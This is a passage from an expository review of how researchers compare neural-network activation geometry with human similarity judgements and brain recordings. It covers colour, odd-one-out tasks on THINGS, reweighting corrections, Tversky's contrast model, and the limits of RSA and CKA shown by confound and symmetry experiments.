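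The steady fall in similarity between nearby hues in vision-language models also still holds, because it depends only on the hues being in the right order. The two studies of colour categories do not depend on CIELAB distances at all, because they compare networks with people's own category borders and colour names.

### Removing red from a network

All these comparisons are correlations, and a network could have human-like distances that its later layers never use. In *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, Fraser and Wielopolski (2025) intervened on the activations instead. They built small autoencoders, networks that compress an input and then reconstruct it. Each one turned a colour's RGB values into an activation vector of four numbers, scaled the vector to length 1 and decoded the result back into a colour.

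Training pulled examples labelled "red", only about 0.09 per cent of the total, towards the direction (1, 0, 0, 0). It also pulled some vivid colours into a plane containing that direction and pushed vectors apart when they came too close. The network arranged the other colours itself as it learned to reconstruct them.

After training, Fraser and Wielopolski removed the part of each vector that pointed towards red. The length of this part equals the vector's cosine similarity to the red direction. If the output of the decoder, the half of the network that reconstructs the colour, changes roughly in proportion to the length removed, the squared error should grow with the square of that similarity. They estimated similarity to red from hue, saturation and brightness. By their formula, a vivid orange 30 degrees from red has a similarity of two thirds, so its squared error should be about 44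 per cent of red's. The figure should be about 11 per cent for a vivid yellow at 60 degrees and zero for a lime green at 90 degrees.

The errors followed this prediction closely. In the network that Fraser and Wielopolski analysed in detail, the error for red rose from 0 to 0.28, close to the 0.25 expected if red came out as middle grey. Errors for lime, cyan, purple, black, grey and white stayed at zero to two decimal places. Squared similarity to red accounted for 99 per cent of the variation in error across colours, but Fraser and Wielopolski had chosen this network because its figure was the highest. The average over all 60 training runs was 95 per cent.

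Permanently deleting the weights for the red dimension was less precise than the first method, which affected only vectors that pointed towards red. The deletion damaged cyan as much as red, because cyan lay at the opposite end of the same axis. Fraser and Wielopolski solved this by training networks with five dimensions and keeping other colours out of the one reserved for red.

The intervention is stronger evidence than a correlation because it changed one component of the activations and left the rest unchanged. The resulting damage shows that the decoder used that component, especially for colours closer to red. However, the experimenters had arranged the geometry themselves, and they measured similarity with a formula rather than human judgement. The experiment shows that closeness in activation space can control how far an intervention's effects spread, but not that it does so in ordinarily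 trained networks.

Savietto and colleagues intervened on ordinary vision-language models, though only to replace one colour with another. They redirected the part of the activations that pointed towards an object's real colour towards a different one, so that a model described a red rose as blue. With directions from averaged activations, the three models reported the new colour in 85 to 96 per cent of trials on photographs. With directions from classifiers trained to detect the same colours, two of the models did so in only 3.7 per cent. A classifier can therefore learn to detect a colour along a direction that has little influence on what the model reports.

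## Object concepts: network distances compared with human judgements

Three numbers can specify a colour, but nobody knows how many an object needs. A candelabra differs from a dog in shape, size, material, use and much else, and people judging their similarity can attend to any of these differences. Researchers have nevertheless collected millions of such judgements and compared them with distances between networks' internal activations.

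### The odd-one-out task

The largest set of judgements comes from THINGS, a collection of photographs of 1,854 kinds of object, each named by a concrete English noun. The psychologist Martin Hebart and his colleagues published it in 2019. People see three objects of different kinds and pick the one least like the other two, which also shows which pair they find most alike. The choice is obvious for a cat, a dog and a candelabra, but people disagree about a knife, a table and a candelabra. Nobody has to rate similarity with a number, so differences in how people use a rating scale don't affect the results.

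Hebart's group first collected 1.46 million answers from 5,301 online workers, and the collection has since grown to 4.7 million. To find out how predictable the answers are, the group also collected 25 answers for each of 1,000 triplets. If 60 per cent of people pick the knife from a triplet, no prediction for that triplet can be right more than 60 per cent of the time. Across the 1,000 triplets, this limit is about 67.2 per cent, while random guessing would be right 33.3 per cent of the time.

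Researchers can apply the same test to a network without having it produce an answer. They record its activation vector for each photograph, calculate the cosine similarity of each pair, and count the object outside the most similar pair as the network's odd one out.

Suppose a layer has two units, one that responds to animals and one that responds to grass. A dog on grass produces the activations (1, 2), a cat on a sofa (1, 0) and a tractor on grass (0, 2). The cosine similarity is 0.89 for the dog and the tractor, 0.45 for the dog and the cat, and 0 for the cat and the tractor. The dog and the tractor are the most similar pair, which makes the cat the odd one out, but most people would presumably pick the tractor.

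The result depends only on which of the three similarities is largest, so the test doesn't require perceived differences to add up, the requirement on which the colour metrics failed.

### What brings a network closer to people

Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues ran this test on more than 70 networks in *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations* (2022). Most had learned to classify the photographs in ImageNet. Others had learned from unlabelled photographs, captioned pictures, or a private Google collection of about three billion labelled images. The table gives some of the results. The last column shows accuracy after a correction learned from human answers.

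| Network | What it learned from | ImageNet accuracy | Agreement with people, raw | Agreement with people, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ImageNet labels | 56.5% | 50.5% | 53.8% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet labels | 76.9% | 50.9% | 56.0% |
| ResNet-50 (SimCLR) | ImageNet photographs without labels | 69.7% | 47.3% | 56.4% |
| ResNet-50 (Barlow Twins) | ImageNet photographs without labels | 71.8% | 42.4% | 50.5% |
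| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet labels | 75.1% | 37.0% | 51.4% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | Pictures with captions | 83.9% | 46.7% | 60.6% |
| ViT-G/14 | Three billion labelled images | 89.0% | 53.9% | 61.2% |

Networks that classify images more accurately agree with people hardly any more often about which object is the odd one out. Across all the networks, the correlation between ImageNet accuracy and raw agreement with people was only 0.099. AlexNet, the oldest and least accurate classifier in the table, agreed with people almost four percentage points more often than CLIP did. The format of the test does not explain this, because better classifiers tended to do better when class labels determined the odd one out. Muttenthaler and colleagues built 50,000 other triplets from a set of labelled images, with two images in each triplet from one broad class and the third from another. Accuracy on these triplets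 correlated with ImageNet accuracy at 0.70.

Neither the number of parameters (a network's adjustable numbers) nor the network's design affected agreement with human judgements. Inception-V1 and the much more accurate NASNet-L, which differ in design but share a training objective (the quantity a network is trained to improve), scored 50.4 and 51.7 per cent. The objective mattered more. Versions of ResNet-50 that differed only in their objective ranged from at least 45.8 to 52.8 per cent, although they classified ImageNet about equally well. Among networks trained without labels, those that learned to push different photographs apart, such as SimCLR, did better than those that only learned to bring altered copies of the same photograph together, such as Barlow Twins.

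Larger and more varied training data also helped, though this is clear only after the correction. All the caption-trained networks and ViT-G/14 then scored between about 60 and 61.5 per cent. The caption-trained networks used between 400 million and 6.6 billion images, with little effect on the score, so Muttenthaler and colleagues doubted that more data would close the gap.

The networks' agreement with people varied widely between concepts. Food and animals were easy for most networks, while sports equipment and objects associated with royalty were hard, especially for networks trained only on ImageNet. On triplets where people almost always agree, the ImageNet networks made errors 10 to 30 per cent of the time. The caption-trained networks and ViT-G/14 made almost none, even without the correction. Much of their disagreement with people is therefore on triplets where people also disagree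 with each other.

### Reweighting the activations

In the example of the dog, the cat and the tractor, the layer has enough information to match people's judgements, but it gives too much weight to grass. If we multiply the animal unit's activations by four, the vectors become (4, 2), (4, 0) and (0, 2). The similarity between the dog and the cat rises to 0.89, the similarity between the dog and the tractor falls to 0.45, and the tractor becomes the odd one out.

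Peterson, Abbott and Griffiths (2018), in *Evaluating (and Improving) the Correspondence Between Deep Neural Networks and Human Representations*, had already shown that such a change works on real networks. They collected 120 photographs in each of six sets and asked more than 1,200 people to rate the similarity of pairs within a set from 0 to 10, until every pair had ten ratings. They modelled the similarity of images i and j as

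sᵢⱼ = w₁fᵢ₁fⱼ₁ + w₂fᵢ₂fⱼ₂ + … + wₙfᵢₙfⱼₙ,

where fᵢ₁ is the activation of unit 1 for image i and w₁ is that unit's weight. With every weight equal to 1, this is the ordinary dot product. They then chose the weights that best predicted the ratings, with a penalty on large weights. The table gives the share of the variation in human ratings that each version explained for VGG, the best of their networks.

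| Image set | Raw | Reweighted, tested on new pairs | Reweighted, tested on new images | Reliability of the ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 0.58 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| Cars | 0.51 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.83 |
| Mixed objects | 0.37 | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| Fruits | 0.27 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.57 |
| Vegetables | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.62 |
| Furniture | 0.19 | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.65 |

The third column overstates how well reweighting works on new images, because an image in a test pair could also have appeared in a training pair with a different partner. When the test images were entirely new, the average rose only from 0.37 to 0.49, compared with 0.68 when images could repeat. Reweighting still improved the fit for all six sets. In a follow-up with 2,880 people, Peterson and colleagues grouped new photographs into categories using either the raw or the reweighted similarities. People learned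 the reweighted categories more easily, so the weights captured something that people use beyond the rating task.

Weights learned on one set usually failed on another. Those learned on fruits explained 0.14 of the variation for animals, compared with 0.58 for VGG without reweighting. Weights learned on five sets and tested on the sixth did much better, scoring 0.53 to 0.63, although the score for animals was still slightly lower than without reweighting. People may attend to different properties when comparing fruits than when comparing animals, in which case no single weighting can be right for both.

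The correction in the 2022 experiment is more flexible. Instead of one weight per unit, Muttenthaler and colleagues learned a full linear map W, which can also mix units together. For a layer of 1,000 units, W contains a million numbers. If Sᵢⱼ is the dot product of the transformed vectors Wxᵢ and Wxⱼ, the model gives the probability that people will pair a and b out of a triplet i, j, k as

p(a, b) = exp(Sₐᵦ) / [exp(Sᵢⱼ) + exp(Sᵢₖ) + exp(Sⱼₖ)].

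Training adjusts W to make the recorded human choices as probable as possible, again with a penalty on large values. The test triplets contained only objects that the map had not been trained on. The map also substantially improved the match with human judgements in two experiments where people arranged photographs on a screen so that similar ones were close together, although it had learned only from odd-one-out answers.

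The effect of the linear map is clearest in CLIP. CLIP's raw distances score about 39 per cent of the way from guessing to the human ceiling, and its transformed distances score about 81 per cent. For AlexNet the figures are 51 and 61 per cent. A linear map can only rescale and combine what is already in the activations, so CLIP's activations must already have contained the information needed to match human judgements, and more of it than AlexNet's. The raw distances suggested the opposite because they weighted that information differently from the way people do.

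The map adds information about which differences matter to people, learned from hundreds of thousands of human answers. Its success shows that human similarity judgements can be recovered from the activations, much as trained classifiers recovered colour categories. It doesn't show that two inputs are alike in meaning whenever their raw activations are close. The weighting of differences in the raw activations is also partly arbitrary, since a later layer can compensate for stretching in an earlier one.

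### The dimensions behind the agreement

A score of 50 or 60 per cent doesn't show which properties the network and people have in common. To find out, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (*Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, 2024) generated 20 million odd-one-out choices from the activations of the network VGG-16, then looked for a small set of dimensions that would reproduce those choices. Every object gets a score of zero or more on each dimension, and two objects are similar if they score highly on the same ones. Applying the same method to the 4.7 million human choices gave 68 dimensions, compared with 70 for the network.

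The network's similarities correlated with the human ones at 0.55, but the dimensions underlying them differed. Raters who did not know which dimensions came from people judged most of the human ones to be about meaning, such as being food or being an animal. More of the network's dimensions were visual, such as being round, green or stringy, or combined visual properties with meaning. Four other networks, including CLIP, showed the same visual bias, though it was weaker in CLIP.

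Even dimensions that seemed to match were not the same. The best-matched pairs correlated at up to 0.80, but some animals scored low on the network's "animal" dimension, while cages and mesh scored high. It looked like a pure animal dimension because the top-scoring photographs showed animals. Mahner and colleagues removed dimensions one at a time to see which of them determined each choice. They found many triplets where the network and people picked the same object on the basis of different dimensions. Agreement on the odd one out is therefore weaker evidence of a shared concept than it appears.

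Networks also differ in which dimensions they have. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (Mahner, Lam and colleagues, 2026) extracted 50 dimensions from each of 162 vision networks and measured how consistently each dimension reappeared in the other networks. People could not interpret 78 per cent of the least shared dimensions, compared with 4 per cent of the most shared. Of the most shared, 80 per cent involved meaning, alone or together with appearance. Networks with more of these shared dimensions also predicted human similarity judgements better.

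The unshared dimensions nevertheless contributed just as much to each network's own similarities as the shared ones. This may partly explain why raw distances match human judgements only moderately well. A distance adds up every difference between two vectors, including differences along dimensions that are specific to one network and mean nothing to people. A learned map can give those dimensions less weight.

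*Similarity-Based Representation Factorization for Revealing Interpretable Dimensions in Representational Data* (Mahner, Lam and colleagues, May 2026) presents a method for finding such dimensions directly from a table of similarities. The method gives each object a score of zero or more on every dimension, so that multiplying two objects' scores on each dimension and adding the products gives approximately their similarity. Applied to the THINGS answers, the method found 35 dimensions that predicted 63.97 per cent of new choices, nearly as many as an earlier model with 66 dimensions that learned from the individual answers. Both models were fitted to human judgements without using a vision network, so their accuracy is a realistic target for networks.

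The method also helps show which property makes two objects similar, which RSA alone does not do. In simulations with known dimensions, each hypothesis about a property was tested against the extracted dimension that matched it best. This test detected real effects at noise levels where RSA missed them.

### Newer and larger models

Results for vision-language models often look much better than those above, but many are based on the models' answers instead of their activations. In *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space*, Sanders, Dickson and colleagues (October 2025) asked several models, including GPT-4o, to rate the visual similarity of every pair among 360 photographs of rocks. They built eight-dimensional maps from the ratings and rotated them to match eight dimensions obtained from people, such as lightness, grain size and shininess. For comparison, they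 built maps from the distances between activation vectors in a CLIP model and a ResNet-50.

| Source of the map | Average correlation with the human dimensions | Correlation for red–green hue | Variation explained in how people classified rocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's ratings | 0.75 | 0.32 | 89.5% |
| CLIP's activations | 0.65 | 0.09 | 72.9% |
| ResNet-50's activations | 0.54 | 0.01 | 55.0% |
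| Human ratings | – | – | 83.5% |

GPT-4o's similarity ratings were better than people's own at predicting how people sorted the rocks into categories. Sanders and colleagues suggest that the model's ratings are a less noisy version of human ones, which is plausible because most pairs had only one or two human ratings. They also suggest that ratings did better than activations because a model that receives both photographs at once can compare them directly, whereas CLIP computes each rock's vector without any information about the other rock. If so, the ratings may depend on a comparison that the distance between two separately computed vectors does not capture.

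*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) summarises a similar study of models' answers, in which Du and colleagues collected odd-one-out choices for the 1,854 THINGS objects from ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision. They extracted 66 dimensions from each model's choices, and many of these were close to human dimensions.

Vectors from language models can still match human judgements well. *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space* (2025) reports that models based on such vectors best explained how similar people find natural scenes. Image networks trained with these vectors matched visual judgements better than the vectors alone did, and matched linguistic judgements equally well.

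*Aligned Machine* (November 2026), the most recent test, compares human judgements with similarities in current embedding models, which are built to turn inputs into comparable vectors. It finds only moderate agreement overall. For models that handle both pictures and text, agreement was highest when people compared two images, lower for an image and a text, and lowest for two texts. The kind of comparison affected agreement more than the choice of model did. Agreement may have been lowest for two texts because training a model to place pictures and captions in the same space makes it less precise about words.

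### Whether human similarity behaves like a distance

All these experiments treat human judgements as the standard and assume that distances could match them. The psychologist Amos Tversky challenged this assumption in 1977. Distance is symmetric, but people judged North Korea to be more similar to China than China is to North Korea. Context also changed their answers. When asked which of Sweden, Poland and Hungary was most similar to Austria, people most often chose Sweden, but when Norway replaced Poland, most chose Hungary. Presumably people grouped the countries by political system when the list included Poland, and by region when it included Norway.

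Tversky proposed that people compare lists of features. In his contrast model,

similarity of A to B = α × shared − β × only in A − γ × only in B,

where "shared" is the combined importance of the features that both things have, and the other two terms are the combined importance of the features that only one of them has. The constants α, β and γ depend on the context. Suppose, with all features equally important, that the two countries share 4, North Korea has 2 of its own, and China, the better known, has 6. If α is 1, β is 0.5 and γ is 0.1, the similarity of North Korea to China is 4 − 1 − 0.6 = 2.4, while that of China to North Korea is 4 − 3 − 0.2 = 0.8. Neither Euclidean distance nor cosine similarity can reproduce this difference.

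The philosopher Nelson Goodman had made a more radical objection in 1972. He argued that a claim that two things are similar has no content until someone specifies in what respect. In his example of luggage at an airport, an onlooker may group the bags by shape and colour, a pilot by weight, and a passenger by destination and owner. On his view, there is no further fact about which bags are most alike.

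Experimenters can reply that a fixed task and a fixed set of objects determine the respect in which objects are compared. In the odd-one-out task, this depends largely on the third object, since a dog and a cat stand out as animals next to a candelabra but not next to a horse. Averaging over all possible third objects gives each pair a definite similarity, relative to the THINGS collection and the instructions. This similarity is always symmetric, because choosing a pair does not put its two objects in order.

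This reply answers Goodman but narrows the conclusion. A network that matches people on THINGS triplets may not match them on another task, which may call for different weights, just as new instructions changed the geometry of perceived colours. The reply also leaves a problem for activation distances. If a network produces one fixed vector per photograph, the distance between two photographs is the same in every context, while people's judgements shift.

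In 1986 the psychologist Robert Nosofsky showed that distances can fit human judgements very well if the weights of the dimensions are allowed to change with the context. Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues applied this idea to networks in *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026). They trained a small network to turn a reference photograph's vector into weights for comparing other photographs, using judgements that people had made with the reference in view. One triplet consisted of a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart. With fixed weights, the dog was the odd one out, because the other two are vehicles. With a deer as the reference, people picked the canoe, and so did the model with changing weights. Changing the weights raised accuracy by up to 15 per cent over a model that had learned a single fixed correction. Accuracy improved for all six networks they tested,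 including three whose vectors had already been brought closer to human judgements by fine-tuning.

The structure of human similarity judgements also depends on what people are comparing. Caglar, Hanson and Hanson (2021), in *Uncovering the Metricity of Representational Spaces in the Brain*, asked people to rate the similarity of 14 colours and, separately, of lowercase letters. They fitted each set of ratings with a flat map and with a tree, in which the dissimilarity of two items is the length of the path between them along the branches. The map explained more of the variation in the colour ratings (96 per cent, compared with 84 for the tree), while the tree explained more for the letters (75 per cent, compared with 65 for the map) and grouped them by shape. Data from the 1950s and 1960s showed the same pattern.

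Caglar and colleagues describe the map as metric and the tree as ultrametric, but path lengths in a tree are also symmetric and obey the triangle inequality. The result for letters is therefore evidence against a smooth, low-dimensional map, but not against distance in general. Tree structure also matters for objects. When Peterson, Abbott and Griffiths drew tree diagrams from people's similarity ratings of animals, the animals fell into sensible biological groups. VGG's raw similarities lacked these groups, but reweighting its features recovered them.

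Caglar and colleagues also scanned people's brains. For colours, the distances between activity patterns in a colour-sensitive visual area reproduced the colour wheel. For letters, the activity patterns fitted a map better than a tree, and the letters fell in alphabetical order. This arrangement had almost no relation to people's judgements of how alike the letters looked. Each scanning experiment had only four participants, so the result needs repeating. If it holds, distances between activity patterns can differ from judged similarity even within a single human brain.

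## Different image features that produce the same similarity matrix

Fodor and Lepore argued that two people could place an animal at the same point in their mental spaces while thinking about different properties. *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues, 2023) describes neural networks that behave this way. These networks learned to classify photographs by a small added mark, and some matched brain recordings as closely as networks that recognise the objects do.

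### Two functions that agree on one set of inputs

They began with a case simple enough to calculate. Every object has two numerical features, which make it a point on a plane, and two systems turn these points into internal vectors. In one system, the dot product between the vectors for objects x and y depends on the straight-line distance between the objects:

s(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²),

where σ controls how quickly similarity falls with distance. In the other system, the dot product is the cosine similarity of x and y, so it depends only on their directions from the origin.

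One dataset contained birds and bicycles, with one category scattered around the point (1, 8) and the other around (8, 1). These centres are 9.9 apart, so if σ is 1, the distance-based similarity between them is practically zero. Their cosine similarity is also low, at about 0.25. Both systems therefore assign high similarity to objects in the same category and low similarity to objects in different categories, so their similarity matrices correlate strongly.

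The other dataset contained dogs and aeroplanes, centred on (1, 1) and (8, 8). These centres are also 9.9 apart, but they lie in the same direction from the origin, so their cosine similarity is 1. The distance-based system still separates the categories, while the cosine system largely fails to. Neither function has changed, but the two matrices now correlate only weakly.

Dujmović and colleagues call the strong correlation on birds and bicycles a mimic effect, meaning that two systems have similar geometries even though they transform their inputs very differently. They call the drop on dogs and aeroplanes a modulation effect, meaning that the agreement between two systems depends on which inputs are tested.

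A mimic effect can occur when two properties of the inputs have matching patterns of differences, which Dujmović and colleagues call a second-order confound. An ordinary confound only has to predict the category. If every photograph of a ship has a blue background, a network can identify ships by the blue. A second-order confound also reproduces which categories are close together and which are far apart. In one of their examples, a system that responds only to how surfaces reflect light and a system that responds only to shape both place glossy balloons near light bulbs and far from dogs.

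### Networks that classify by one pixel

To test whether this can happen in large networks, Dujmović and colleagues trained the image network VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs in ten categories. They measured the distances between the categories in its last convolutional layer, then chose a pixel location for each category so that the distances between locations had a rank correlation above 0.9 with those between categories.

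Suppose the network's distances are 0.2 between dogs and cats, 0.8 between cats and ships, and 0.9 between dogs and ships. If the marked pixels for dogs, cats and ships are in columns 10, 14 and 30 of the same row, the corresponding distances are 4, 16 and 20 pixels. The two sets of distances correlate at 0.99, although the pixels have nothing to do with what dogs, cats or ships look like.

Dujmović and colleagues added to each photograph the pixel assigned to its category and trained more copies of VGG-16 on the altered images. For comparison, they trained other copies with pixel locations whose distances were uncorrelated or negatively correlated with the category distances. All these networks classified the altered images perfectly but did little better than chance without the pixel. The normally trained network did equally well with and without it.

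When the images contained the pixel, RSA scores between the normal network and networks with the matching placement were about as high as those between two normally trained networks. Networks with uncorrelated placements scored much lower, and those with negatively correlated placements scored lowest. When the images lacked the pixel, all three kinds scored low, with no significant differences between them.

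Moving the pixels would not have changed the scores so much if the pixel networks had learned the same features as the normal network and only their final classifiers had relied on the pixel. That was a reasonable suspicion because, in this experiment, the pixel networks started from weights trained on ordinary photographs.

### Matches with monkey and human visual cortex

The next comparison used recordings from the inferior temporal cortex of two macaques that had seen 3,200 images from eight categories, including faces, boats and chairs. Networks learned poorly from a single pixel with so few images, so Dujmović and colleagues used a white patch of 5 by 5 pixels. They trained these networks from scratch so that the networks would have learned nothing from ordinary photographs.

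When the patch locations mirrored the monkeys' category distances, the networks matched the monkeys about as well as networks trained on ImageNet and then on the unaltered images. According to the supplement, *Some pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using representational similarity analysis*, the difference was not significant (p = 0.38), though this does not prove that the scores were equal. When the comparison used individual images instead of category averages, the patch networks scored higher than those trained on unaltered images. Other patch placements gave significantly lower scores, and removing the patch made all the scores low.

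In both experiments, Dujmović and colleagues had placed the marks based on the target distances, but a natural confound would not be tailored to a monkey's brain. For a comparison with human brain scans, they therefore placed single pixels using only the category structure of the images. Pixels for people and animals were close together and far from those for inanimate objects, and pixels for faces were closer to one another than to those for bodies. Networks trained with these pixels also matched the human data about as well as normally trained networks (p = 0.65), while networks with randomly placed pixels scored significantly lower.

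Any property that varies with the category structure could therefore produce the same match. Photographs of dogs and cats probably resemble each other in colour, texture and shape more than either resembles photographs of ships. (Category structure can also raise CKA scores.) Dujmović and colleagues conclude that researchers are likely to make the mistake of inferring a shared mechanism from a high score. This goes further than their evidence because their simulations, as they acknowledge, cannot show whether such a confound produced any published result.

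Some evidence suggests that real scores depend on more than the objects. The images shown to the macaques had objects in random poses on random backgrounds, so Malhotra and Bowers (2024) could test the contribution of the backgrounds separately. They found that the backgrounds accounted for a good proportion of networks' success in predicting the neurons' responses. They measured how well networks predicted neural activity rather than using RSA, but researchers use both kinds of score to argue that networks recognise objects as brains do.

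The modulation effect also has a counterpart in real data. Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam found that the match between networks and human visual cortex depended on the images, and could range from no correlation to nearly the highest score possible given the noise.

### The same distances from differently organised units

Two networks can produce the same distances between inputs even when their units respond to different features. Suppose a layer has three units and the inputs are three handwritten digits. In one network, each unit responds to a single digit, so the activation vectors are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). In another, each unit responds to every digit except one, so the vectors are (0, 1, 1), (1, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 0). No unit in one network responds to the same digits as any unit in the other. But any two digits are √2 apart in both networks, so their distance matrices are identical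 and their linear CKA is 1.

Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) used training to produce a difference of this kind in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML. They trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard dataset. For some networks, they added a training term that pushed units with the same preferred digit to respond alike. Units in these networks came to specialise in one digit, while units in the ordinary networks responded to several. Both kinds of network classified about 98.5 per cent of digits correctly.

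The table gives averages over 20 training runs of each kind. The similarity scores compare each kind of network with ordinary networks.

| Measure | Ordinary networks | Specialist networks |
|---|---|---|
| RSA | 0.958 | 0.961 |
| CKA | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| Fit after rotation (Procrustes R²) | 0.950 | 0.941 |
| Similarity in the organisation of units | 0.958 | 0.502 |
| Tendency of units with the same preference to connect, second convolutional layer | 0.277 | 0.501 |
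| Accuracy on heavily blurred digits | 31.8% | 28.2% |

The differences in RSA, CKA and Procrustes scores were not significant, but those in the last three rows were. Bertram and colleagues measured the organisation of units by treating each unit as a point whose coordinates are its responses to the images. They then compared the pattern of distances between units in the two networks. The usual procedure treats each image, rather than each unit, as a point.

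The usual scores are somewhat sensitive to specialisation. When Bertram and colleagues made the extra training term five times as strong, RSA fell to 0.90 and CKA to 0.94. The difference in accuracy on blurred digits was also small, and its cause is unclear, because the extra term changed both how selectively the units responded and how they were connected. Bertram and colleagues' claim that the networks have fundamentally different internal architectures is a strong description of these results. The experiment does show that three common scores can indicate near-perfect agreement despite a large change in what individual units do.

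They also found that, in recordings of 1,139 cells from mouse retina, a well-chosen 5 per cent of the cells could reproduce the whole population's geometry almost perfectly. We can therefore get a high similarity score without examining how most of the cells behave.

### The same function with different distances

Networks can also perform the same task in essentially the same way and still have different similarity matrices. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) shows how this happens when the inputs have a symmetry. In its simplest example, the inputs are directions around a circle and the network has four units. Each unit has a preferred direction, and its activation is the cosine of the angle between that direction and the input, or zero if the cosine is negative. The preferred directions are 90 degrees apart, but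 the whole set can be rotated by any angle.

If the preferred directions are 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, an input at any of these angles activates only one unit. The four activation vectors are (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0) and so on, and every pair is √2 apart. If we turn all the preferred directions by 45 degrees, each of the same inputs activates two units at about 0.71, and neighbouring inputs share one active unit. The activation vectors of neighbouring inputs are now 1 apart, while those of opposite inputs are still √2 apart. For these four inputs, the linear CKA between the two networks is about 0.82.

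Suppose the inputs were red, yellow, green and blue, in that order around a hue circle. The original network would place red equally far from yellow and green, while the turned network would place it closer to yellow. Yet a weighted sum of the activations recovers the input perfectly in either network. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth prove that turning the preferences this way does not change performance on any task that treats all directions alike, provided that the readout turns with them.

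The effect shrinks as more units cover the circle. If each unit still responds to half the circle, the largest change in cosine similarity falls from 0.5 with four units to about 0.10 with eight and 0.025 with 16. But the effect can still be large in a layer with many units. In some training runs, 15 units gradually lined up along only four directions. In others, a penalty on activity left only four units active.

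Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth also trained 1,000 small autoencoders to reconstruct one handwritten Japanese character at 180 different rotations. Among networks with 15 active units, the similarity between the activations for two images 25 degrees apart depended strongly on where the units' preferences fell (a correlation of 0.76), but reconstruction error did not (0.03). The further apart two networks' preferences were, the lower the CKA between the networks (a correlation of −0.91).

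These results apply only when the task respects the symmetry. Objects in ordinary photographs are mostly upright, so a network that recognises them may benefit from treating some angles differently. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth found that similarity matrices also changed with rotation in three standard vision models, but do not claim that the changes were irrelevant to what the models do.

*Not all solutions are created equal* (2025), by Braun, Grant and Saxe, reaches a related conclusion for deep linear networks, which have several layers but can only compute weighted sums of their inputs. Many settings of the weights produce the same output, and as the network moves between them, its RSA score with another network can fluctuate unpredictably. The score becomes stable if a constraint, such as keeping the weights as small as possible, leaves only one similarity matrix. However, different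 constraints can select different matrices for the same function.

The two four-unit networks work in the same way except for the angle of their preferences, but a researcher who required identical similarity matrices would reject one as a model of the other. This is a problem for a cautious use of RSA that an early version of *The pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using representational similarity analysis* (Dujmović and colleagues, 2022) recommends. The 2022 version argues that a mechanistically correct model must reproduce the similarity structure, so researchers can at least use RSA to reject wrong models.

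### What a match in geometry was meant to show

Supporters of RSA can reply that it was designed to compare systems whose units do not correspond, which requires ignoring what individual units do. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* describes the distance matrix as a summary of a population's activity that leaves out the roles of single neurons. With suitable treatment of noise, this summary captures all the information that a weighted sum of the activities could extract. In *Representational models*, Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte (2017) present RSA as one of three complementary methods, another of which examines what each neuron or measurement channel responds to.

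Other researchers had described the limits before these experiments. Haxby and colleagues warned in 2014 that RSA cannot show whether two people's brains respond to the same features, or predict how a brain will respond to a new image. Bertram and colleagues accept that the standard scores "were never intended to assert mechanistic or circuit equivalence".

This defence works better against Bertram and colleagues' criticism than against the pixel experiments. If later processing depends only on the geometry, it doesn't matter which unit does what. But a researcher who wants to know whether a network and a brain both recognise objects by shape needs to know which property of the images produces the distances, and RSA discards that information too. Someone who holds, like Churchland, that representations match if their relations do still has to specify the images, because the relations may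 match on one set of images and not on another.

Some published conclusions go beyond geometry. In a 2016 study cited by Dujmović and colleagues, Cichy and colleagues found that network layers and stages of human visual processing had corresponding similarity matrices. They concluded that the brain's visual hierarchy emerges "as the result of task constraints of object categorization". The matrices alone cannot establish this, since a network that relied on a confound might produce the same correspondence. Kriegeskorte wrote in 2015 that object-recognition networks learn representations "highly similar" to those in inferior temporal cortex. This is correct if "representations" means geometries, but readers can easily take it to mean more.

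Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins argue that deep convolutional neural networks are already similar enough to the brain to explain how it recognises objects. In *Deep convolutional neural networks are not mechanistic explanations of object recognition*, Grujičić replies that RSA cannot settle this, partly because the choice of distance measure can change which mechanism best fits the data. In a 2014 study, Ramírez and colleagues scanned people's brains while they looked at faces turned to five different angles. Neurons that each respond most to a single angle fitted the data best under correlation distance, but under Euclidean distance, neurons that respond alike to a face turned left and a face turned right fitted equally well.

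Grujičić also discusses *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human Inferior Temporal Cortex Well*, in which Storrs and colleagues compared nine networks with human visual cortex. Networks with different designs matched the brain about equally well. According to Grujičić, Storrs and colleagues concluded from this that the networks had developed similar representations. But two networks can each match the brain moderately well without matching each other. The choice of images could also explain why all the networks did well.

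Many researchers now describe RSA more carefully. *Vision-Language Models Align with Human Neural Representations in Concept Processing* (2024) specifies that RSA compares geometries, not the features behind them. *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) defines its score as agreement on which stimuli are relatively similar. Both titles still refer to alignment with human representations without mentioning geometry.

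### Telling rival features apart

Varied image sets are useful because a coincidental match should weaken when the images change. But a second set may have the same confounds as the first, since most collections of photographs contain the same broad division between animals and artefacts.

Statistical corrections are less helpful. Testing on held-out images does not expose a confound that those images share, and researchers can only subtract the influence of properties they have thought of. Dujmović and colleagues also recommend combining RSA with other measures, including CKA. But Bertram and colleagues' results suggest that RSA, CKA and Procrustes scores should not count as independent evidence, because all three missed the same change.

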